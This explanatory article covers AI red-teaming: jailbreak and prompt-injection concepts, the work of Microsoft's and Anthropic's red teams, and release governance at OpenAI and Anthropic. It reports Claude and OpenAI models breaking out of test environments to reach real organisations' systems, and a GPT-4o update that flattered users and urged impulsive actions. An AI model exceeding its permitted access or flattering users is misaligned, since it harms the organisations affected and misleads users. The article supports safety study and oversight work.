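# Red-teaming at AI companies: who does it, how findings are reported and how companies judge them

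## What is red-teaming at an AI company, and what counts as a finding?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use their own staff and outside experts to do this, and also take reports from people they don't know. A *finding* is a reported failure together with its evidence, usually a transcript of the exchange and the steps that produced the failure. Findings still need checking, because a genuine transcript may show a trivial failure or an alarming one that nobody can reproduce.

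The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in the simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and the practice then spread through computer security. The entry *red team* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, still defines the term in this older sense, as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation so that its defenders can learn from the result.

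Language models widened the meaning of red-teaming. Unlike breaking into a server, getting a chatbot to write something cruel requires no unauthorised access, only typing into the same box as every other customer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the change as a move from the security of the model towards provoking it into undesired or incorrect responses. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined red-teaming broadly, counting discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws to look for. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) thought that definition too vague to build rules on, since it left open which behaviours a test should catch, who should take part and how anyone should report the results. They compared six public exercises, most of them by companies, and found no common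 standard for reporting. The organisers of only three published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found.

### Four activities under one name

The oldest of these activities is attacking the company's own systems. Testers try to steal customer data, passwords or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and they may get in through a badly configured server without using the chatbot.

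A capability test examines what a model can do when little or nothing restricts it. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who tested whether its model could help someone do harm by biological means. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), reports that the experts used a special interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and that Anthropic taught them how to get round the model's refusals. This suits a capability test, because a refusal shows very little about what the model knows.

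Testing the safeguards is a different job, in which the tester assumes the model has a dangerous capability and tries to reach it. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or account checks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks and 198,000 attempts on one set of filters, which yielded one high-risk vulnerability.

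Finally, testers look for unwanted behaviour in ordinary use, such as a wrong dose in an answer about cough syrup or an assistant deleting a file nobody mentioned. It is debatable whether this counts as red-teaming. *STAR* (2024) treats red-teaming as adversarial by intent, which distinguishes it from innocuous conversation with a model. But a tester can also look for failures by asking innocent questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for another, called Gopher, and produced about 500,000 conversation-opening questions that drew offensive replies.

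People who do one of these jobs often know little about the others. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the scanning and exploitation of ordinary software that a real intruder would try. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge because attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether that is AI or ordinary software.

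### The model and the product built on it

A language model by itself turns text into more text. Customers use a product, in which the company has combined the model with instructions, filters, monitoring and often tools such as a web browser. There are stages in between. In its account of incidents during its cyber evaluations in 2026, Anthropic distinguishes between a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safety training, a safety-trained model, and the public release, which also has classifiers and monitoring. The models in those incidents had the safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring.

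Microsoft tested both the model and the product when it built Bing Chat on OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 20 specialists first probed the model with none of Microsoft's protections in place. Later, more than 50 tested the chat product in weekly rounds and found new risks, even though they started from the earlier testers' list. OpenAI gave 41 outside experts early versions of GPT-4 and versions with protections still in development. It summarised the results in a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

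Testers therefore have to state which version they used when they report a finding. Outside testers cannot always choose the version. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) explains that some work with the deployed Claude and others with non-commercial versions that have different protections. A dangerous answer from a model with fewer protections is evidence of what the model can do, but a customer may not be able to get the same answer. Nor does a safe model guarantee a safe product. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

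### The working vocabulary

To illustrate most of the terms, suppose a publisher of detective novels uses an AI company's model to run a reading assistant on its website. The assistant must not give away endings, reveal the titles of unannounced books, or solve the weekly prize crossword.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, the model refuses to give the murderer's name when a reader asks outright, but gives it when the reader disguises the question as some other task. If the same disguise also gets the model to reveal the unannounced titles and the crossword answers, it is a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. United Nations University compares a universal jailbreak to a master key, rather than a lockpick that opens a single lock.

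In a *prompt injection*, instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads lead it to act against its user's interest. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to find apartments, where one listing contains text meant to make the assistant recommend it whatever the person wanted. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that people keep using this term when they mean jailbreaking, in which the user works against the company's rules rather than a third party working against the user.

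A *classifier* is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The publisher might run one over every reply to catch a culprit's name. It would miss some replies that reveal the name, perhaps through a riddle, and block some harmless ones about innocent characters. The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. Anthropic says its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

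*Uplift* is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other tools and information available. It is measured against a *baseline*, such as a web search or a weaker model. If the assistant gives away the ending of a 1934 novel that any encyclopedia summarises, the uplift over a web search is nil, but if the novel is due out next month, the uplift is the whole ending. Anthropic makes the same point about real software in a post on Claude Fable 5, its 2026 model. A jailbroken model that could have found Log4Shell, a software flaw, when it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the baseline is higher and the same behaviour gives an attacker no uplift.

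*Triage* means sorting incoming reports by whether they are valid, how serious they are and who must deal with them. A leaked ending, a complaint about slow replies and a flaw in the login page would each go to different people at the publisher, and the login flaw would probably be handled first. *Severity* is a judgement of how much harm a confirmed finding could cause and how easily. Extracting one old ending after forty attempts would rank low, while a sentence that anyone can paste in to get next season's list would rank high. Some companies now rate severity on a numbered scale.

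### Why a finding is not like a software bug

With an ordinary bug, such as a booking form that crashes on 29 February, the same input causes the same crash every time. An engineer fixes it by finding and changing the faulty line. Sinha and colleagues note that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes like this, which small code changes often fix.

A model's answers vary from one run to the next. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the pick differs from the most likely choice, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random picks. Changing either can make the model answer a borderline request it would otherwise refuse; *The Instability of Safety* (2025) is about these inconsistent refusals.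 A tester who sees a failure once and a company that tries the same prompt once without seeing it may therefore both be reporting accurately.

The system being tested also changes, so a report without a date and a version soon becomes impossible to check. A company can replace a model within weeks, or adjust a filter without renaming the product. Anthropic warns that Fable 5's classifiers might change in response to feedback or to how they behave in real use.

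Repair also differs, because nobody can point to the line in a trained model that lets the secret out. According to Sinha and colleagues, many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and more than a decade of research on images altered to fool image-recognition systems has made little progress. They rightly add that the contrast with software is not absolute. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general cure, and the protocol that routes traffic between networks on the internet is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. In such cases engineers patch known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with the weakness recorded as a class and each working attack as a separate instance of it.

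The hardest difference is that someone has to decide whether the output is harmful at all. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, then adds that the headline is false. A program that only searches for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, though a person might well call it harmless.

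To test how much the choice of evaluator matters, Wan and colleagues ran one automated attack on two of Meta's Llama models and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight automatic evaluators: a refusal-phrase search, three classifiers, and four versions of a larger model acting as judge. All eight agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of which were failed attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human reader had marked as successes. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. Two of the classifiers disagreed about which Llama model was more vulnerable, while the human labels showed little difference between the models.

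Some of this was error, as when a classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The rest came from different ideas of success. One evaluator may check whether the model did what the request asked, while another checks whether the result could hurt anyone. The human labels came from a single annotator, and Wan and colleagues offer them only as a reference point. Still, only five of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none.

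### From transcript to repair

Whoever receives a finding has to decide whether the reported behavior happened, whether it matters, and whether it can be fixed. In the publisher example, a reader asks the assistant for help with a school exercise about a 1934 novel, and the assistant names the murderer in its reply.

The reader reports it, with the full transcript, the date and the version of the assistant. Some companies run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. An outsider who plans to keep testing will also look for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within set rules.

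Next the staff try to reproduce the failure. They enter the same prompt twenty times, and the assistant names a murderer in six of the replies. If that 30% rate is about right, a single try would miss the failure seven times out of ten, so one try without a failure would not have refuted the reader. The staff check the book and find that only four of the six names are correct; the assistant made up the other two. The success rate is therefore 30% if breaking the rule is enough and 20% if the assistant has to name the real murderer, and the staff have to say which they mean.

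The case doesn't seem severe at first, since the ending is in every encyclopedia. Then someone tries the same wording on a novel due next month, whose text the publisher had loaded into the assistant's library, and gets that ending too. The finding is now much more serious, even though the reader's transcript has not changed. A finding can also be less serious than it first seems. In national security testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a single concerning-sounding output is not enough to cause real-world harm, because a model would have to give precise and reliable information across many tasks.

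The publisher could fix the problem by rewording the assistant's instructions, adding a classifier, or asking the AI company to retrain the model. It could also take the unpublished novels out of the library, which would prevent most of the damage without changing the model. Real repairs also combine quick and slow measures. Against prompt injection, OpenAI uses both safety training and automated monitors that it can update rapidly when a new attack appears. OpenAI calls prompt injection a long-term challenge that requires it to keep strengthening its defences, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported for Fortune that the company thinks such attacks may never be fully "solved". A problem described as "fixed" may still occur, but it has often become rarer, harder to trigger or less damaging.

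The last step is to retest. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to verify that a fix has not introduced new problems, so the staff run the original prompt again, then some rewordings of it, and then a batch of harmless questions to check whether the assistant has started refusing those. Twenty clean runs of the original prompt would be weak evidence that the problem is gone. If the fix had only cut the failure rate from 30% to 5%, all twenty runs would still come out clean about 36% of the time (0.95^20). More runs and more variants make the test stronger. Anthropic describes using a language model to turn prompts that human testers have refined into hundreds or thousands of variations. The publisher can keep such a set and run it again when the AI company replaces the model.

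## Who does the red-teaming inside the companies?

AI companies employ people full-time to find failures before customers or attackers do. Microsoft has one central team that tests products from across the company, while Anthropic has several teams that each look for a different kind of failure. A team's place in the company affects how early it sees a product, what it may attack, and whether anyone has to act on its findings.

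### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, building on its existing security red teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's work. At first the team looked mainly for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning model. Between 2021 and October 2024 it carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, both bare models and finished applications such as Microsoft's copilot assistants. The paper does not give the team's size. Its 26 authors were all at Microsoft but may not all belong to the team.

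The testers describe each threat under five headings: the system under test, the actor they are imitating, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact. Suppose a scammer sends an email with hidden instructions to someone whose AI assistant summarises their mail. The system is the assistant, the actor is the scammer, and the technique is a prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often struggle to separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read. If the assistant then shows its user a malicious link, the impact depends on whether the link installs malware, steals data or does something else.

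Microsoft's testers imitate attackers and also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when it reaches an ordinary user than when someone has worked to extract it. They advise teams to start from the impact and work backwards to the attack. One customer might use a model to write stories and another might use the same model to summarise patients' records, where a mistake could do far more damage. A small model that can provide only rudimentary information about chemical weapons may not need testing for that danger.

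In one of the paper's cases, testers played a hostile user of an application that used generative AI to process video. They scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could exploit it with a specially made video file to reach internal resources and gain privileges that no customer should have. The weakness had nothing to do with the AI model. Sinha and colleagues found this kind of conventional security work lacking in the AI red-teaming papers they reviewed.

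The people who ran the video application fixed the flaw by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network. At Microsoft, the red team usually only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. The testers therefore don't have to judge their own repairs, but they depend on other people's budgets and timetables. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say that the red team can hold back a product. They also don't say how many findings the product teams fixed, postponed or rejected, so the paper is better evidence of what the red team can find than of its influence inside Microsoft.

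According to the paper, partner teams at Microsoft run the standard safety benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions that make it easy to compare models. This leaves the red team free to look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. In one operation, the testers connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could scam someone in a spoken conversation.

The other lesson is to test more than once. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attacks and fixes, because a fix can introduce new risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect this work to end. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

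### How Anthropic divides the work

Anthropic's best-known testers belong to its Frontier Red Team, which mostly studies capabilities. Anthropic describes the team's job as finding the full extent of what AI systems can do and anticipating what comes next. The team had 11 people when Schechner wrote about it for the Wall Street Journal in late 2024. In July 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to lead a new cybersecurity team within the group, at a salary of $485,000 to $690,000. The lead would hire researchers, study how Claude could attack and defend computer systems, and build defences that other organisations can use, according to the advertisement, *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* (2026).

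Much of the team's output looks more like research than an attempt to break a product. The team writes about cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems on a blog that Anthropic intends for policymakers, civil society and other researchers. In one project described there, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Another tested how much Claude helped staff perform complex tasks with a robot dog.

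The team also studies real misuse, and testers can use the findings to choose which attackers to imitate. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes the team's analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around a network they had already broken into. The share the team scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The team had picked accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the rise may not hold for all banned accounts.

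A separate group, the Safeguards team, tests whether people can misuse the products Anthropic sells. Part of this work is *policy vulnerability testing*, which Anthropic says the team does with outside experts on topics covered by the company's Usage Policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude. The team also hires specialists in attacking products. The job advertised in Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) includes testing for payment fraud, coordinated manipulation of accounts, and attacks that chain several weaknesses together. Applicants need experience breaking into software and jailbreaking models, and a public record of their work, such as flaws they have disclosed. The engineer will work with the product, engineering and policy teams to turn findings into improvements.

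Alignment testing looks for harm that comes from the model itself, such as deceiving its user or sabotaging a task. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic set a target of 1 October 2026 for making these assessments more systematic. It plans for them to examine how Claude tends to behave and to use interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models. The company also plans to check its methods on models it has deliberately misaligned. If assessors miss a fault that their colleagues planted, they have less reason to trust a test that finds no faults in other models.

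All three groups might test Claude's ability to find flaws in software. The Frontier Red Team would measure how good Claude is at it, the Safeguards team would try to get the public product to help with it despite its protections, and the alignment researchers would check whether Claude attacks a system when nobody has asked it to. A good result in one test is only weak evidence of a good result in the others.

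### The Frontier Red Team's reporting line

Anthropic's own documents differ on where the Frontier Red Team belongs. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a job advertisement that was online in March 2026, places the team in the company's Policy organisation. On 11 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks*, 2026), Anthropic announced the new Anthropic Institute, which brought together the Frontier Red Team and two teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Anthropic put the Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder, and kept Public Policy as a separate organisation under Sarah Heck.

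The advertisement that mentions Policy was therefore probably out of date, or about to be. The July advertisement for a cybersecurity lead fits the new arrangement, since it lists Policy among the other Anthropic teams the lead will work with. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, still named Logan Graham as the red team's leader that month. The team's web page doesn't show whom he reports to. Most likely, the team is part of the Institute and Graham reports to Clark, though the last direct statement of this dates from March.

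Neither Policy nor the Institute sells Claude, so in both places the team reports to someone other than the head of a product, though this doesn't give it a veto. According to the July advertisement, the cybersecurity lead is responsible for "informing and making difficult decisions at the highest levels of the company", including how widely to distribute advanced capabilities and how to safeguard the model. This is a larger role than Microsoft describes for its red team, but the advertisement doesn't specify who makes the final decisions.

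A red-team result has delayed at least one release at Anthropic. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*, which retells a TIME magazine investigation, describes five team members receiving trial results at a conference in February 2025. The results indicated that the coming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. After hours of analysis, the five still couldn't say whether the model was safe, so Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. This is only one case, and the account is second-hand.

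OpenAI and Google also red-team their models, but their tests of GPT-4 and Gopher don't show who leads the internal testers or whether those testers can delay a product. Microsoft and Anthropic differ a good deal from each other, so OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI may not work like either of them.

### What automation has taken over

Automated red-teaming means using software, often including another language model, to write attacks, run them and judge the answers. Microsoft's testers built a free tool for this called PyRIT. A tester gives it a goal, and it can produce many variations of a prompt, convert them into other forms, hold a multi-turn conversation and score the replies. It can also repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often a failure occurs, which would be tedious by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they went from probing entirely by hand to manual probing supported by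 automation because of the tool.

Scoring is easiest to automate when the harm is easy to recognise. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can judge well enough whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They do not trust it with medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where how dangerous an answer looks may not match how accurate or useful it is. In several operations they had to ask specialists to assess content that neither they nor a model could evaluate.

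People also have to decide what counts as a failure. Microsoft's testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing someone in distress, such as a person who had lost a relative or who spoke of self-harm. A list of banned words is not enough to tell a good reply to that person from a bad one. The testers are working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour. Failures are also hard to define across languages, because what counts as harmful may change from one culture to another. When the testers tried Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well, although the later stage of training had been in English only. They did not establish whether this holds for languages with less text to learn from.

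Anthropic wants to automate much more of its red-teaming. Its roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for an internal red-teaming method, "likely involving significant automation", that outperforms the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. The company expects to need this against state-backed attackers, who could assign large teams to getting past its safeguards. The target is ambitious and hard to check, because the public, partly redacted version of the roadmap doesn't define what would count as outperforming the bounty. The company still wants people who can invent attacks. In its advertisement for a Safeguards engineer, it asks for a record of discovering new ones, as well as the ability to build automated tests.

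### What red-teamers say about their employers

Companies have little reason to publish their internal arguments. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked testers about them. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work on generative AI, found through social networks and other participants. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions. Of the other 15 people, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms and two worked on government projects. These 15 interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. Ren and colleagues labelled 266 recurring points in the transcripts and grouped them into themes.

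The most common complaint was that testing began too late. Eleven participants said it began only after the software had been built, and four described cases where it began just before release. By then a serious finding means expensive changes and a late product, so managers have a reason to resist it. One tester at an outside firm and his colleagues managed to interrupt the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, and the system's defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Managers were at first amused by the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. A tester at another outside firm said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win.

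Some companies tested only as much as a regulator was likely to check. One participant shared a fixed list of keywords with three colleagues, and their discussions did not go beyond it. Another tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. An engineer at an online retailer said her employer aimed to be the "second least" compliant company, since the regulator would probably go after the worst. Ren and colleagues call this attitude "mediocracy".

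Red teams also tended to have little status. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another case the red team was four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. One woman said her managers gradually shifted the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained, left or moved to other work. Bullwinkel and colleagues recognise the same strain at Microsoft and say testers need to be able to step away and get support.

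Automated tools were less popular than Microsoft's experience might suggest. Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. However, one tester who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a model used ChatGPT to turn one false story into many. His colleagues adopted the method, and he said that their small team then began to lead the exercises.

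The sample is too small and too narrow to show how common any of this is. Participants who recommend acquaintances tend to recommend people like themselves. The average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming. Only two were women, and the account of how pornography checks became women's work rests largely on one person. Nobody interviewed the managers described in these accounts. Chinese rules on sensitive terms also shape some of the work, which makes the findings harder to apply to Anthropic or Microsoft. The interviews do show ways an organisation may weaken a red team that are worth looking for elsewhere.

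### Close to the developers or independent?

A red team that works beside the developers can test early, while a design is still easy to change. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red-teamers throughout development for this reason, and they think this would also make managers less likely to see red-teamers as troublemakers. Microsoft's rounds of attack and repair also depend on regular contact between testers and developers.

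In-house staff can also examine records that outsiders never see. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Only after that disclosure did Anthropic search the transcripts of its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a post published under the Frontier Red Team's heading, describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. An outside tester could hardly have found these cases without the transcripts.

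The argument for independence is that colleagues come to share assumptions. A participant in the interview study said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because he was a university researcher describing company teams. Another participant's manager told the testers to skip attacks already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. That is a poor assumption for AI systems, because a known attack may keep working in a slightly different form.

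Testers who don't work for the developer can also face this pressure. The two testers who described managers wanting the defenders to win both worked for outside firms, and a client who can end the contract may have as much influence over a tester as an employer does. Who employs the testers probably matters less than who can stop a test, who sees the results and who has to respond to them. A company could let its red team work with developers from the first design and still have the team report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

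In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further, arguing that red teams should also examine the organisation itself. Their report for Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. They find that most red-teaming of generative AI consists of gathering a group of people, giving them access to a finished system, inviting them to make it misbehave and analysing the results. They compare this with research on how routine practices contribute to disasters such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. By that standard, a schedule that gives a red team only four days before a launch is also a weakness, and prompting the model will not reveal it.

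## What happens when a company's own staff find a problem?

The people who test a model rarely decide whether to release it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, staff write up evidence of serious danger for senior colleagues, and top executives make the final decision. Many findings never go through this process, either because the process doesn't cover the behaviour or because the person who noticed the problem had no testing role.

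### How OpenAI judges whether a model is too dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure that the company uses only for risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework covers three abilities of AI models: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research to the point where models improve themselves.

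Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests that measure a dangerous ability indirectly. The company decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and the report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. The group weighs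 all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were. OpenAI doesn't set a number of successful attacks that would decide the result.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or advise that the safeguards are inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

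The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group reviews the evidence for leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair.

The main check on the executives is the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they also got it to agree that directors must consider only its mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when making safety and security decisions. These powers help only if the board hears about a problem. Employees, including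 testers, can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. The finding means that Astra might have had these capabilities, but does not prove that it did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, explains that the company has sometimes acted on such doubts before, treating a model as past a threshold without direct evidence.

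According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI kept many Astra and cyber-related research projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when the company wrote most of the document.

It is less clear who now prepares the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff were taking over these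 subjects within existing teams, so the dispute may be largely about whether that arrangement still counts as a Preparedness team.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic set capability thresholds and promised specific safeguards for models that crossed them. Staff wrote a report on what the model could do and, if necessary, another on the safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then made the decision and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

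Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes periodic risk reports on what its models can do, how they could cause harm, and how far its safeguards reduce the danger. In some circumstances, outside experts review a report with few or no redactions. They can criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but the company still decides what to release. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. A decision to pause would now depend partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

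The change affects how red-teamers can use their findings. When a threshold comes with a fixed obligation, testers with evidence that a model has crossed it can hold executives to that obligation. In a risk report, the same evidence is one part of a broader argument, and executives may decide that other safeguards make up for it. But the old yes-or-no thresholds were hard to apply when test results were inconclusive, as they were before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A report can describe that uncertainty better.

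### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not help when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April 2025, ten days after issuing the current version of the framework. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

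OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second account, published on 2 May, disclosed that some of the company's expert testers had had doubts before the release. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

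The problem began in training, where OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Several sources contribute to the score, and the April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main source, which had been limiting sycophancy.

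OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The model did well on most of the fixed sets of test questions, including those about its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. People seemed to like the new version. But some of the experts who tried talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no test for it that a model had to pass before launch.

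The company had to choose between favourable measurements and its testers' impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial was poor evidence of whether the model had become more sycophantic, because people often like being agreed with and a more sycophantic model could easily score better. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model and was using similar ratings to check it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they came from a different method. The episode doesn't show how often such impressions are right. OpenAI did not say how many earlier updates had "felt" off to a tester and then caused no trouble, and without that number it is easy to overrate the testers in hindsight.

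OpenAI had begun the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

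OpenAI also changed its launch rules. Before the incident, it had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) to track progress, and a bad result did not directly block a release. It promised to treat these problems, along with unreliability and personality faults, as reasons to block one, even when the evidence was indirect or came only from testers' impressions, and even if an A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

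### GPT-6.1 Astra

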